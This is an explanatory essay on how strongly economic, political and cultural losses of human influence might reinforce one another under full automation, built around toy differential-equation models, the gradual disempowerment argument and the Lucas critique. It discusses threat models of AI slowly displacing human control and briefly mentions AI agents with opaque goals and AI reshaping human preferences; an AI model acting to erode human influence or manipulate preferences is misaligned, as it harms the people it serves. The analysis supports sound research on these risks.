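# Estimating how strongly economic, political and cultural influence affect one another under full automation

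## What is a coupling strength, and why is it hard to measure?

A coupling strength measures how much a change in one social system changes another per unit of time. For example, if people lose a tenth of their influence over the economy, the coupling strength between economy and politics determines how much influence over government they lose each year as a result. Researchers who model the long-run social effects of artificial intelligence need these numbers because some of them expect AI to weaken human influence in several parts of society at once, with each loss causing further losses in the others. They are most concerned about full automation, in which machines can do every economically useful task at least as cheaply as people. No society has reached full automation, so researchers can't measure its coupling strengths directly from past data.

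### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known version of this worry. It uses the phrase to mean a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states, as opposed to a sudden takeover by AI. It starts from the claim that these systems serve people tolerably well in large part because they need people. Firms need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only through human minds. As AI does more of this work, the systems need people less, and much of the pressure to serve human interests fades.

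Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to expect that people who lose influence in one system will not be able to use the other two to win it back. First, influence passes between systems whether or not it serves human values. Money, for example, buys lobbying even when the buyer's aims are bad for people. Second, people who lose their wages turn to the state for support, so the state has to support more people just when it depends less on their taxes and labour. Third, companies, ministries and publishers all have an incentive to replace people with cheaper AI.

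An appendix to the paper traces how each system influences each of the others. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) gives examples. Economic power pays for political campaigns, and regulation determines which industries stay profitable. Economic power also controls media platforms, so people who earn less can fund fewer independent news outlets and universities. Cultural narratives limit what is politically feasible.

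*Gradual Disempowerment* does not estimate the strength of any of these links. It has no equations, and it lists thresholds and interaction effects among the open research questions. Writers who accept the framework also disagree about where disempowerment starts. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that it starts in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else.

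### The three-system example

A small model shows where the missing numbers would go. Write one equation for each of the three systems:

dxᵢ/dt = sᵢ − r·xᵢ + k·(sum of the other two x)

The label i stands for the economy, politics or culture. The variable xᵢ is the fraction of their influence that people have lost in that system, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and dxᵢ/dt is its change per year. The push from automation, sᵢ, is the loss that automation would cause each year if nothing else acted. The recovery rate, r, is the share of lost influence that people regain each year, for instance through elections, unions or new laws. If the coupling strength, k, is 0.02, a loss of ten percentage points in another system adds 0.2 points a year to the loss in system i.

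All the numbers in this example are invented. Take s = 0.01 and r = 0.10, and suppose people have lost 30% of their influence in the economy, 20% in politics and 10% in culture. For politics, automation adds 1 point to the loss each year and recovery removes 2. The other two losses sum to 40 points, so with a coupling strength of k = 0.02 they add 0.8 points a year, and political influence recovers slowly, by 0.2 points a year. If only the coupling strength changes, to k = 0.04, they add 1.6 points and the political loss grows by 0.6 points a year.

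*Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026), for example, uses a system of this form, with three differential equations linking human cognitive capacity, data quality and AI capability in a loop. The three-system example is cruder because it uses one k for six links that surely differ, and it lets x rise above 1, where x has no meaning.

Even so, it separates mechanisms that the verbal argument combines. Indifferent channels belong in k. A shifted burden is partly k and partly a lower r in the system that takes it on. The general incentive to replace people raises all three values of s at once, so it is not coupling. Kulveit (2025) relies heavily on this last mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a personal post. He argues that falling reliance on humans affects every system simultaneously, so the systems may fail in correlated ways. Such correlated failures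 could occur even if k were zero.

### Calibration, estimation and validation

Calibrating a model means choosing parameter values so that it agrees with data, historical analogues or expert judgement. Estimation is narrower and means inferring a value from data by statistical methods, with a stated margin of error. Usage varies between fields. *Statistical Validation of Computer Models* (2026) uses "calibration" for estimating a computer model's unknown parameters from physical data. Economists often calibrate some parameters by taking them from outside sources and estimate the rest, a distinction reflected in the title of *Choosing What to Calibrate and What to Estimate in Structural Models* (2026).

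Validation tests whether the finished model represents the real system well enough for its intended use. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), it requires data that were not used in calibration. This is difficult even in the physical sciences. *Statistical Validation of Computer Models* notes that data are often too scarce to split between calibration and validation, and that when the same data are used for both, errors in the fitted parameters affect the test and the usual statistical thresholds no longer hold.

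Sahoo's paper is an example of how calibration is done in this field. Its central equation tracks the capacity of human institutions to contest AI recommendations. In this model, full delegation to AI removes 8% of that capacity a year, and disuse removes another 9%. Sahoo takes these rates from studies of outsourcing, privatised prisons, military contracting and skill loss, but they fit the evidence loosely. Some of the skill studies report losses of 10–20% a month, which Sahoo converts to 60–95% a year, yet the baseline for disuse stays at 9%. Both rates also describe erosion within institutions rather than links between the economy, politics and culture.

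When Sahoo varies the two rates, the time until the loss becomes irreversible ranges from 40–50 years with slow rates to 8–12 years with fast ones. That range reflects parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers in the equations. Varying the numbers does not reveal structural uncertainty, which is doubt about the equations themselves. The capacity equation has two loss terms and no recovery term, so capacity can only stay level or fall at any positive rates. Sahoo reports that the endpoint is the same in all three scenarios and treats this as a sign of robustness, but the constant endpoint comes more from the form of the equation than from the evidence behind the rates.

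Model discrepancy is the statistical term for the gap that remains between a model and the real system when the model's parameters are set to their best values. Climate modellers can sometimes see signs of it. *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (2026) describes a case in which raising one parameter improves the simulated effect of clouds on outgoing heat in a region but worsens the simulated total of outgoing heat. The modeller then has to decide which target matters more, and no calibration method can settle that. But because both targets have been measured, the modeller at least knows that something is wrong. No such measurements exist for checking a model of full automation.

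### Three obstacles to measurement

There is plenty of data on how societies change. *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* (2026) models how democracy, inequality and income per head have changed together in 148 countries and territories since the Cold War. Production in all of them depended on human labour, and full automation would end that dependence. Adding more countries or longer time series of the same kind would make the estimates more precise for societies that need workers, but the data would still not include a fully automated society.

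The second obstacle is that researchers have no agreed measure of "influence". They have good indices of related things, such as the Human Development Index, which combines education, life expectancy and income. But a population that lived comfortably on the output of machines it did not control could score well on all three and still have no influence. It is also unclear whose influence should count. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the convincing versions of the disempowerment argument either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among some humans. If a few hundred owners direct the whole economy, humanity as a whole has kept its influence even though nearly everyone has lost theirs. The baseline is also open to dispute: *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that the argument depends on how well present systems serve people, and that an error about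 this would affect everything built on it.

These disagreements matter because the value of k depends on how influence is measured. Suppose one researcher's index of economic influence shows only half the loss that another's does. To explain the same political change, the first researcher needs a coupling from economy to politics that is twice as large. We therefore can't tell whether two studies agree about the world just by comparing their values of k.

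The third difficulty is that causation runs both ways. Researchers have tried to separate the two directions using real data. Spaiser, Ranganathan and colleagues (2014), in *The Dynamics of Democracy, Development and Cultural Values*, fitted many candidate differential equations to data from 65 countries for 1981–2006. In the best ones, democracy grows once human development passes a threshold, and values that stress individual freedom and equality follow. Culture added little to predictions of democratic change. Ruck, Bentley and Lawson (2020), in *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development*, found nearly the reverse in 109 nations over the twentieth century. Tolerance of outsiders predicted later democracy and secular values predicted later income, but neither income nor democracy predicted later values.

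The two studies differ in ways that might explain the conflict. Spaiser and colleagues modelled changes from one year to the next, whereas Ruck and colleagues looked ten or twenty years ahead. Ruck and colleagues also had no global value surveys from before 1990, so they reconstructed earlier values from the answers of people born in earlier decades. They add that time order can rule out some causal explanations but cannot establish one. There is also structural uncertainty about which equations to use. An earlier team, Abdollahian and colleagues, wrote equations in which values drive democracy, fitted them to similar data and judged the fit good. Spaiser and colleagues objected that the team had never tried the alternatives, many of which fit better.

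Even a clean estimate might not be a single number, because the strength of one influence can depend on another variable. In an equation from the *Correction* (2015) to the study by Spaiser and colleagues, the yearly change in emancipative values equals 0.028 × democracy × (life expectancy − 0.585), with every indicator on a scale from 0 to 1. Where life expectancy is 0.9, a full point of democracy adds about 0.009 a year to those values. At 0.585 it has no effect, and below that it lowers them. The three-system example leaves out this kind of dependence because it treats k as a constant.

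AI makes coupling even harder to measure because automation pushes on all three systems at once. Suppose people have lost 10% of their influence in each system, the losses are growing by 0.4 percentage points a year, and r is still 0.10. A push of 0.014 with no coupling would produce this pattern, and so would a push of 0.006 with a coupling of 0.04. If the parameters stay fixed, the losses level off at 14% in the first case and 30% in the second, but the two cases look identical in the year of observation.

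### The objection that societies push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the gradual scenarios on different grounds, arguing that they contain only feedback that reinforces the danger and none that restrains it, and that they treat people as onlookers. Past technological upheavals brought organised resistance, from the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811–1812 to the writers' strike over AI in 2023. Jedlička expects more of it, partly because AI now threatens skilled professionals who are better placed to organise. Countries would also diverge. The European Union, with its social insurance and labour protections, might absorb job losses that would cause turmoil elsewhere. People also act on their expectations. Jedlička's "social singularity" is an upheaval set off by the mere anticipation of very advanced AI, and it could redirect or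 halt the technology before it arrives.

The recovery term in the three-system example already includes a mild form of pushback, restoring the same fixed share of the loss every year. Under Jedlička's mechanisms, r would rise as losses grow, perhaps abruptly. Some couplings could become negative, as when unemployment leads more people to vote and so increases their influence over government. Parameter values would also differ between countries. Anticipation would need a new term, because the equation depends only on losses that have already occurred. Most of this is structural uncertainty, which a better estimate of k would not remove.

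Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to weaken protest. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers, and a revolt is more likely to succeed when soldiers refuse to fire, so automating factories and security forces would take away both kinds of leverage. Jedlička's charge that the scenarios have only reinforcing feedback is too strong. In the post on shell games, Kulveit grants that states can regulate economies and that culture can influence states, but replies that each remedy relies on another system under the same strain. Kulveit and colleagues also don't treat the outcome as settled, since they think intervention is still possible, and a successful backlash would be one form of intervention.

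Much of this dispute is about timing. The machine-breakers' labour was still needed, and Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived, so they are weak evidence about a fully automated society. They are better evidence about the years before it, when strikes could still do economic damage, and Jedlička does expect the main social reactions before or during the spread of AI. Recovery could then be strong early and weak later, and the result would depend on how much people secured in the meantime. Jedlička concedes that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that the paper offers no systematic procedure for building scenarios from its mechanisms. The critique adds terms to the equation, but their values, like that of k, are still unknown.

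## How far do the conclusions depend on the assumed coupling?

In the three-system example, people's loss of influence levels off if the coupling strength k is below a critical value and grows without limit if k is above it. Even when the loss levels off, it is larger than automation alone would cause. Researchers therefore need a precise estimate of k if it is close to the critical value, where a small error can change the conclusion. Far below that value, even a sizeable error hardly matters.

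### Deriving the threshold

Write m for the average loss across the economy, politics and culture. A loss in any one system adds to the other two at rate k and shrinks at rate r, so adding up the three equations and dividing by three gives

dm/dt = (average push) + (2k − r)·m

Once the push stops, the average loss across the three systems shrinks if 2k is smaller than r and grows if 2k is larger. Subtracting one equation from another shows that the gap between any two systems' losses always closes, at rate r + k, because coupling spreads losses to the less affected system. So only the loss that all three share can keep growing.

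The loop gain, G = 2k/r, expresses the same condition as a fraction. If people lose one point of influence in every system, the losses in the other two cause each system to lose another 2k points a year. A loss lasts 1/r years on average, so this adds 2k/r, or G, points in total. Those points cause a further loss of G², then G³, and the sum 1 + G + G² + … equals 1/(1 − G) as long as G is below 1. With k = 0.03 and r = 0.10, G is 0.6, and coupling multiplies a shared disturbance by 2.5. With the same r, G reaches 1 at the critical coupling, k = 0.05, where the model goes through a bifurcation, a change in the number or stability of its resting states.

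If automation pushes on the economy alone, by 0.01 a year, a third of that push raises the average loss and the rest widens the gap between the economy and the other two. The economic loss then settles at 0.0033/(r − 2k) + 0.0067/(r + k).

| Coupling strength k | Loop gain | Economic loss | Political and cultural losses | A shared disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | settles at 10% | none | halves every 7 years |
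| 0.03 | 0.6 | settles at 13.5% | settle at 6% each | halves every 17 years |
| 0.045 | 0.9 | settles at 38% | settle at 31% each | halves every 69 years |
| 0.055 | 1.1 | never settles | never settle | doubles every 69 years |

Raising the coupling k from 0 to 0.005 adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the economic loss. Raising it from 0.045 to 0.05 takes the loss from 38% to growing without limit. The recovery rate r matters just as much. If r were 0.08, a coupling of 0.045 would already be above the critical value. Sahoo writes that the three systems lock into "coupled degradation". In this model, that corresponds to a loop gain of at least 1, so the claim depends on the ratio of k to r, neither of which has been measured.

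The threshold describes the long run, though, and outcomes on either side of it diverge slowly. Starting from no loss, the economic loss after 20 years is 10.4% with k = 0.045 and 11.5% with k = 0.055. After 50 years, it is 18% and 26%. Even with k = 0.055, the loss takes about 135 years to reach 100%. A government that cared only about the next two decades could ignore the difference between these two values. It would also struggle to tell from two decades of data which side of the threshold it was on.

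### Unequal links

When the six links differ in strength, the condition comes from epidemiology, where modellers use it to work out whether an infection that passes between several groups will spread. *Why the Spectral Radius?* (Brouwer, 2022) explains the method. Applying it to the three systems means arranging the six couplings in a matrix and dividing each by the recovery rate of the system where the loss began. Each entry is then the total loss that one point of lost influence in one system directly causes in another before people regain that point. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is the factor by which losses grow or shrink on each pass, once they have settled into their most persistent pattern. If no link is negative, losses die out when that eigenvalue is below 1 and grow when it is above 1.

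With equal links, the eigenvalue is the loop gain, G = 2k/r. In an epidemic, it is the basic reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people one infected person infects in a population with no immunity. Brouwer gives the early growth rate of a simple outbreak as the recovery rate times (R₀ − 1). This formula also matches the example, since substituting r for the recovery rate and G for R₀ gives r(G − 1) = 2k − r.

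The average coupling is a poor guide to this eigenvalue. Suppose the six links average 0.03 and r is 0.10 everywhere. If all six links are equal, the loop gain is 0.6. If the economy and politics affect each other at 0.09 and culture is isolated, the loop gain is 0.9. If the link from the economy to politics is 0.18 and the rest are zero, the loop gain is zero. In that last case, a push of 0.01 on the economy reduces people's economic influence by 10% and their political influence by 18%, with no further losses.

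Even if a researcher shows that economic power strongly affects politics, they must also show an effect in the other direction to establish that disempowerment feeds on itself. In a loop of two systems, losses die out if the product of the two couplings is smaller than the product of the two recovery rates, so a weak enough return link can prevent runaway losses even when the outward link is very strong.

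### Losses that outlast their cause

The linear model allows only two outcomes, settling at one level or growing for ever. Real feedback is likely to be weak at first, stronger as losses mount, and limited in the end. A one-variable model has these features:

dx/dt = s − x + g·x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is an overall measure of lost influence, scaled so that the feedback reaches half its maximum at x = 1, and is no longer a percentage. The unit of time is the average time a loss would last without feedback. The feedback's maximum strength, g, serves as the coupling.

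With no push (s = 0), x = 0 is always a stable resting state. Any others satisfy x² − gx + 1 = 0, so a second stable state exists, making the system bistable, only if g is above 2. At g = 2.5 the resting points are 0, 0.5 and 2. The middle one is unstable and is the threshold between the other two. A loss of 0.3 shrinks to zero because recovery outweighs feedback, while a loss of 1 grows to 2 because feedback outweighs recovery.

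A steady push moves these points. At g = 2.5, a push of 0.10 leaves the loss resting at about 0.17, but a push of 0.11 sends it to about 2.2, because the low resting state disappears once the push exceeds roughly 0.105. The loss also depends on past conditions, which is called hysteresis. If the push ends after the loss has reached the high state, the loss falls only to 2. Eliminating the high state would take a push of about 0.275 in the opposite direction.

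Whether the damage lasts depends on g. At g = 1.9, a push above about 0.144 still causes a sudden jump in the loss, but the loss drops back once the push falls below about 0.049. A society with g = 1.9 could therefore recover from too much automation by scaling it back far enough, while at g = 2.5 even scaling it back to nothing would not be enough.

Recovery slows before the jump, which gives some warning. At g = 2.5 and a push of 0.10, small disturbances take about five times as long to fade as they do with no push. But the strength of the feedback is hard to see in advance. At a loss of 0.05, the feedback cancels only an eighth of the recovery, so a researcher who measured the coupling then and assumed it was linear would conclude that the system was safe.

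### Links that dampen

Suppose economic loss reduces political loss, for example because unemployment raises voter turnout, while political loss still increases economic loss. A rise in economic loss then lowers political loss, which in turn lowers economic loss, so the loop counteracts the original rise. In the linear model, losses in a two-system loop with one stabilising link can't grow without limit, however strong the links are, provided that each system also recovers by itself. Strong links only make the losses oscillate as they shrink. With r = 0.10 and links of 0.2 and −0.2, each full oscillation takes about 31 years, and the losses shrink by 96% in that time.

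Longer loops are less protected against growing swings. If the economy affects politics, politics affects culture and culture affects the economy, and the three links are equally strong but one is negative, the swings grow once each link is more than twice as strong as the recovery rate.

Two negative links make a reinforcing loop again. Kavadar, Demirci and Isik (2026), in *Near-critical interior dynamics in a model of state—society interaction*, describe the power of the state, L, and the power of society, S, as restraining each other:

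dL/dτ = L(1 − L − a₁₂S)

dS/dτ = ρS(1 − S − a₂₁L)

Here a₁₂ and a₂₁ measure how strongly each side restrains the other, ρ is society's relative speed of adjustment, and τ is time. A stronger state weakens society, which then restrains the state less. The product a₁₂a₂₁ is the gain around this loop. If a₁₂ and a₂₁ are both below 1, the two sides reach a stable balance, and the time needed to return to it grows roughly as 1/(1 − a₁₂a₂₁) as the gain approaches 1. There is no second stable state in this range, so slow recovery does not by itself mean that an irreversible loss is near.

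Kavadar and colleagues' algebra is sound, but their simulations add nothing to it. They chose their parameter values instead of estimating them. The run they describe as close to the threshold has a product of 0.26, while the two comparison runs have 0.35 and 0.34, and small disturbances die out faster in the "near-threshold" run than in either of the others.

*On the Joint Evolution of Culture and Political Institutions* (Bisin and Verdier, 2024) models why some political reforms last, and its coupling can take either sign. In the model, institutions are the weights that two groups, elites and civil society, carry in policy decisions, and culture is the share of one group that holds a particular set of values. Institutions and culture are complements when a change in one causes a change in the other that reinforces the first, and substitutes when the response counteracts it. If each system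 also has diminishing returns, substitutes are always stable near a resting point. Complements are stable only if the product of the two long-run responses is below 1, which is the loop-gain condition again.

They also define a cultural multiplier, the extra long-run institutional change that comes from culture responding too. When a reform acts on institutions alone, culture's response doubles the reform's direct effect if the product of the two responses is 0.5, and reduces it by a third if the product is −0.5.

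One of their examples has an elite of idle aristocrats and working bourgeois who live partly off taxes on workers. The bourgeois can gain by giving workers some control over taxes, since workers produce more when they expect taxes to stay low. Lower taxes make aristocratic values less worth passing on to children, so the bourgeoisie grows, and a larger bourgeoisie is more willing to share power. But if the elite starts with too much power, this process never begins and society stays extractive. A democratising reform could therefore transform a country near that threshold and do nothing for one far from it, so a study comparing countries would detect the effect only in those near the threshold.

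In an example about corruption, civic values and formal political power are substitutes. Some citizens' civic values lead them to monitor officials. Giving citizens more political power helps these values spread, but once they have spread there is less reason to give citizens formal power, so the reform partly reverses itself.

Bisin and Verdier found no historical study that had estimated the size of these multipliers, but a few studies indicate the sign. Research on the Kuba Kingdom in seventeenth-century Central Africa and on rubber extraction in the Congo Free State suggests that culture and politics are substitutes, while research on forced mining labour in Peru and Bolivia suggests that they are complements. Because these few cases include both signs, assuming a positive coupling between culture and politics needs its own evidence.

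### Where the 2026 models get their numbers

Several models published in 2026 apply the same mathematics to human ability and knowledge. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) links fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, with crystallised intelligence, which is acquired knowledge, so that each supports the other. The variables measure ability rather than loss, so weaker links are harmful in this model. Before AI is introduced, the product of the two couplings is 0.53 times the product of the rates at which the two abilities return to their resting levels.

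That ratio determines how AI's good and bad effects balance. Suppose AI strengthens the damping of fluid reasoning by a proportion n and reasoning's contribution to knowledge by a proportion p. Both abilities end up lower if p is less than n, and higher only if p is more than 1.89 (1/0.53) times n. Between those limits, knowledge rises and reasoning falls.

The 0.53 comes from assumptions rather than measurement. Jolakoski and colleagues assumed that fluid intelligence falls from 100 at age 20 to 88 at age 60 while crystallised intelligence rises from 100 to 105, and picked one of the parameter sets that met these and a few other conditions. They varied the effects of AI without fitting them to data. If AI can weaken reasoning's contribution to knowledge by more than about 1.23 times its original strength, the stable state can merge with an unstable one and vanish as AI improves. The threshold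 for knowledge's contribution to reasoning is 2.6 times its original strength. Both thresholds shift if more of people's knowledge comes from a constant outside source, another quantity that nobody has measured.

In the model, a stabilising link also protects only while each system recovers by itself. When AI reverses the effect of knowledge on reasoning (fluid intelligence) and also reduces the damping of reasoning, the two abilities cycle permanently, with a period of about 31 years. Reasoning then swings between 9 and 43 on a scale where 100 is average, far outside the range of the assumed ageing data. Jolakoski and colleagues treat these cycles only as a structural possibility.

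A threshold can also appear in a paper's text without following from its equations. In *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, the variables are human cognitive capacity (H), data quality (Q) and AI capability (M), and u is the degree to which people rely on AI:

dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r_H

dQ/dt = cH − dαuM + r_Q

dM/dt = eQ − fβαuM + r_M

The r terms stand for outside help such as education and data curation, and the other letters are positive constants. For any fixed u, these equations are linear and have a single resting state, which is stable whenever u is above zero. This contradicts the paper's claim that the state with high capability loses its stability once u passes a critical value. M does not appear in the equation for H, so there is no feedback loop through human cognition. More reliance lowers the resting levels smoothly, and the paper's critical value is only the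 point where data quality changes most steeply in a simulation. The parameters are illustrative, and the paper says it offers a conceptual framework, not a validated model. Better parameter values would not produce the claimed bifurcation, because the form of the equations rules it out.

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), changing a single parameter, α, reverses the conclusion. People in the model learn in order to solve their own problems, and their effort adds to a shared stock of general knowledge as a by-product. AI that gives good personal advice reduces the reward for learning, so the stock may shrink. Effort e reduces a person's payoff by e^α/α, and a smaller α means that people respond more strongly to changes in the reward for learning.

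When the stock of knowledge is already small, it collapses if the effort people choose to make falls faster than the effort needed to maintain it. If the stock halves, the effort needed falls to 25% of its earlier level. If α is 1.2, the effort people make falls to about 18%, which is too little, and the stock keeps shrinking towards zero. If α is 1.3, their effort falls only to about 31% and the stock recovers. Below the dividing line of α = 1.25, better AI advice enlarges the range of starting points from which knowledge collapses, and beyond a certain accuracy the high-knowledge state disappears.

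*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds. It cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, as partial evidence for the mechanism. That fall is consistent with people making less effort, but it does not show whether α is above or below 1.25. The critique also disputes the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax that assumption in an extension where AI generates its own data, and the low state then retains some knowledge instead of none.

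Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make more use of data. In their model, people keep a skill by practising it and lose it by delegating the work to AI. They delegate more as AI becomes better than they are. The model has two stable states, one with full human capability and one with none, and the paper puts the danger point at an AI capability of about 0.85, where 1 is the level of a human expert. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) describes a similar pair of states, in which the high one disappears at a critical intensity of AI use.

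They fitted the rate of forgetting to four studies of lost skill and report that it varies about 25-fold. That comparison mixes units, since the highest rate is per training session and the lowest is per month. When the rates are all converted to months, the rate for doctors performing colonoscopies with AI is over 40 times the rate for airline pilots using autopilot. Yet a tenfold change in this rate moves the threshold only between 0.825 and 0.915. The threshold depends more on the form of the model. In the differential equations, the high-capability state loses stability at 1. The figure of 0.85 comes from a simulation of many individuals, in which random variation tips people into dependence at a lower value.

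Park and colleagues also tested whether past data favour their threshold model over three curves of steady decline, using average mathematics scores from seven rounds of PISA, an international school test, between 2003 and 2022. Their model fitted best, but it beat a logistic curve by only 1.7 points on the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing models. Statisticians usually treat a gap of less than 2 as weak evidence. The two models differ far more in their predictions beyond the data. As AI improves, the logistic curve continues to decline gradually, while Park and colleagues' model predicts a sudden collapse from which people recover very slowly, if at all.

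## Why might relationships estimated from the past fail under AI?

A model that fits past data well can still be wrong about the effects of AI, because the relationships in the data depend on how people behaved at the time. If AI changes what governments and firms need from people, all three may behave differently, and coefficients estimated from their earlier behaviour may no longer hold. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976).

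### Lucas's argument

In the 1960s and 1970s, economists compared policies using large statistical models. They estimated the coefficients from past data, entered a new policy and computed the outcome. This works only if the coefficients stay the same when the policy changes, and Lucas argued that in general they do not. Households and firms decide what to spend, produce and invest partly based on what they expect, and their expectations depend on policy. A new policy therefore changes their decision rules, which the coefficients describe.

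One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit that refunds firms part of the cost of new equipment. Economists had estimated its effect as if firms expected every credit to be permanent. But governments use these credits to fight recessions, and a firm that expects a credit to end soon has a reason to buy equipment before it does. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, Lucas calculated that switching it on raises the stock of equipment firms want by about 4.5 times the standard estimate. He thought a better treatment of delays would probably reduce this figure somewhat.

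Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over short periods, because modellers kept re-estimating their equations to follow gradual changes in behaviour. But he argued that good forecasts gave no evidence about a policy nobody had tried. He also thought that researchers could predict people's response to a new policy only if it followed a rule that people understood, since otherwise researchers cannot know what people expect. Automation follows no announced rule. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) asked 10,980 US adults about AI's future abilities and its effects on work in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, and the answers varied widely.

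### The trade-off between inflation and unemployment

The standard example is the Phillips curve. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips showed that British wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. Two years later Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for American prices and called it a menu of choices between inflation and unemployment. The relationship broke down in the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment rose together.

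*Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) shows that the early papers were more careful than the popular account suggests, in which economists believed in a fixed trade-off between inflation and unemployment until Lucas refuted it. Phillips called his conclusions tentative, and Samuelson and Solow warned that policy might shift the curve within a few years. But the large forecasting models, which Lucas criticized, did imply a permanent trade-off.

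Lucas explained the curve with a model of sellers who have incomplete information. A seller sees the price of her own product rise. If demand for it has grown, she should produce more, but if all prices are rising, she has no reason to. She can't tell at once which is happening, so she attributes part of the rise to each. Adding up all sellers gives

output above trend = θβ × (inflation − expected inflation)

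Here β measures how much more sellers produce when their own product really becomes more valuable. It depends on technology and tastes, so Lucas expected it to be fairly stable. Sellers attribute a fraction θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²) of a surprise price rise to their own market, where τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. Policy affects both σ² and expected inflation.

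Suppose β is 1, the two variances are equal, so that θ is 0.5, and people expect 2% inflation. A year of 4% inflation then raises output 1% above trend. An economist with data from this period would find a stable relationship and might conclude that permanent inflation of 4% would keep output 1% above trend. But once people expect 4%, output returns to trend. If the new policy also makes prices more erratic and σ² triples, θ falls to 0.25, and a surprise of the same size has only half its earlier effect.

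### Deep parameters

The proposed solution is to estimate what economists call deep parameters, such as people's preferences and the available technology, which stay the same under any policy. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) explains that the modeller keeps these parameters fixed, replaces the old policy rule with the new one and solves the model again. A statistical model that has learned only the combined result of behaviour and policy does not allow this substitution.

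Data from a single policy regime can't show which parameters would stay the same under another. Vansteenberghe cites a 1976 result by Thomas Sargent in which two equations fit the data equally well under the existing policy rule, but only one still holds when the rule changes. The modeller has to use theory to choose between them, and the theory may be wrong. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) objects that the usual theory assumes people are perfectly rational, which they are not.

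Deep parameters can also drift. Lucas noted in a footnote that technological change shifts production functions, the equations that relate inputs to output. Economic models of AI still take many such parameters from the period before AI. For example, Korinek and colleagues' assumed value for how easily tasks can replace one another traces back to an earlier estimate for three broad groups of occupations. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, calls this the deepest limitation of such work, including his own model, because AI may change what a firm is and what labour does, while the parameters describe the economy before that change. Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Monetary Policy*, argues that AI makes it harder to tell temporary fluctuations from structural change, so central banks should not rely only on past relationships between inflation and economic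 slack.

Preferences may be no more stable than technology. The essay *Post AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) compares people living with much more capable AI to a five-year-old living with her parents, who can change many of her wishes by explaining consequences or showing her something new. If AI could do the same to adults, preferences would be a product of the cultural system, and a modeller could not treat them as fixed. AI agents may also replace the people who make decisions. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that training methods leave an agent's goals opaque, so economists can't be sure what it is optimising. A coefficient estimated from the behaviour of human managers might not apply to the agents that replace them.

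More flexible statistical methods may help with modest changes. In *Can a Transformer "Learn" Economic Relationships?*, Gupta and Imas trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, on data from a simulated economy and tested it on policy settings that were not in the data. It generally got the direction and rough size of the economy's response right, but its predictions swung too much and sometimes changed sign. A linear model of the kind Lucas criticised had about ten times the mean squared error. The transformer had an advantage in this comparison because it was given the parameters of each new setting, but it also beat a standard statistical filter in a follow-up without them. The same equations governed the old and new settings in every test. Gupta and Imas do not claim that the results extend to a complete change of regime, and they doubt that existing structural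 models would work under one either.

### Does the critique matter in practice?

Lucas showed that an equation's coefficients can change when policy changes, but not how much they usually change. Econometricians check whether they changed in a particular case by testing for super exogeneity. Suppose a central bank changes how it sets interest rates. If the equation relating interest rates to the amount of money people hold keeps the same coefficients afterwards, the interest rate is super exogenous for that equation, and Lucas's critique does not apply to that change.

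In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. They used a super exogeneity test on British money demand to show how data can refute the critique, and reported that many other studies had refuted it for other relationships. According to Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues in *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, Keynesian economists in the 1970s and 1980s also answered Lucas with econometric studies and concluded that his general principle had no relevance for practical modelling.

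Later work, which Vansteenberghe surveys, is divided. Jesper Lindé found in 2001 that the super exogeneity test can't detect the Lucas critique in small samples even when it matters. Glenn Rudebusch replied in 2005 that weak tests were unlikely to explain the lack of evidence for the critique, and judged that it was only modestly important for models of monetary policy. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer found that some models with forward-looking behaviour, which was meant to solve the problem, may be less stable than older models without it.

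Policy can also hide a relationship. Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro pointed out in 2020 that if a central bank offsets every rise in demand, the data will show little connection between demand and inflation, however strong the underlying one is. Social couplings could look weak for the same reason. Suppose the true coupling in the three-system example is 0.06, but welfare payments and limits on campaign spending cancel half of its effect. A researcher would measure 0.03, which gives a loop gain of 0.6 when the recovery rate is 0.10. If governments dropped those policies because they no longer needed voters' cooperation, the loop gain would rise to 1.2 and losses would grow without limit.

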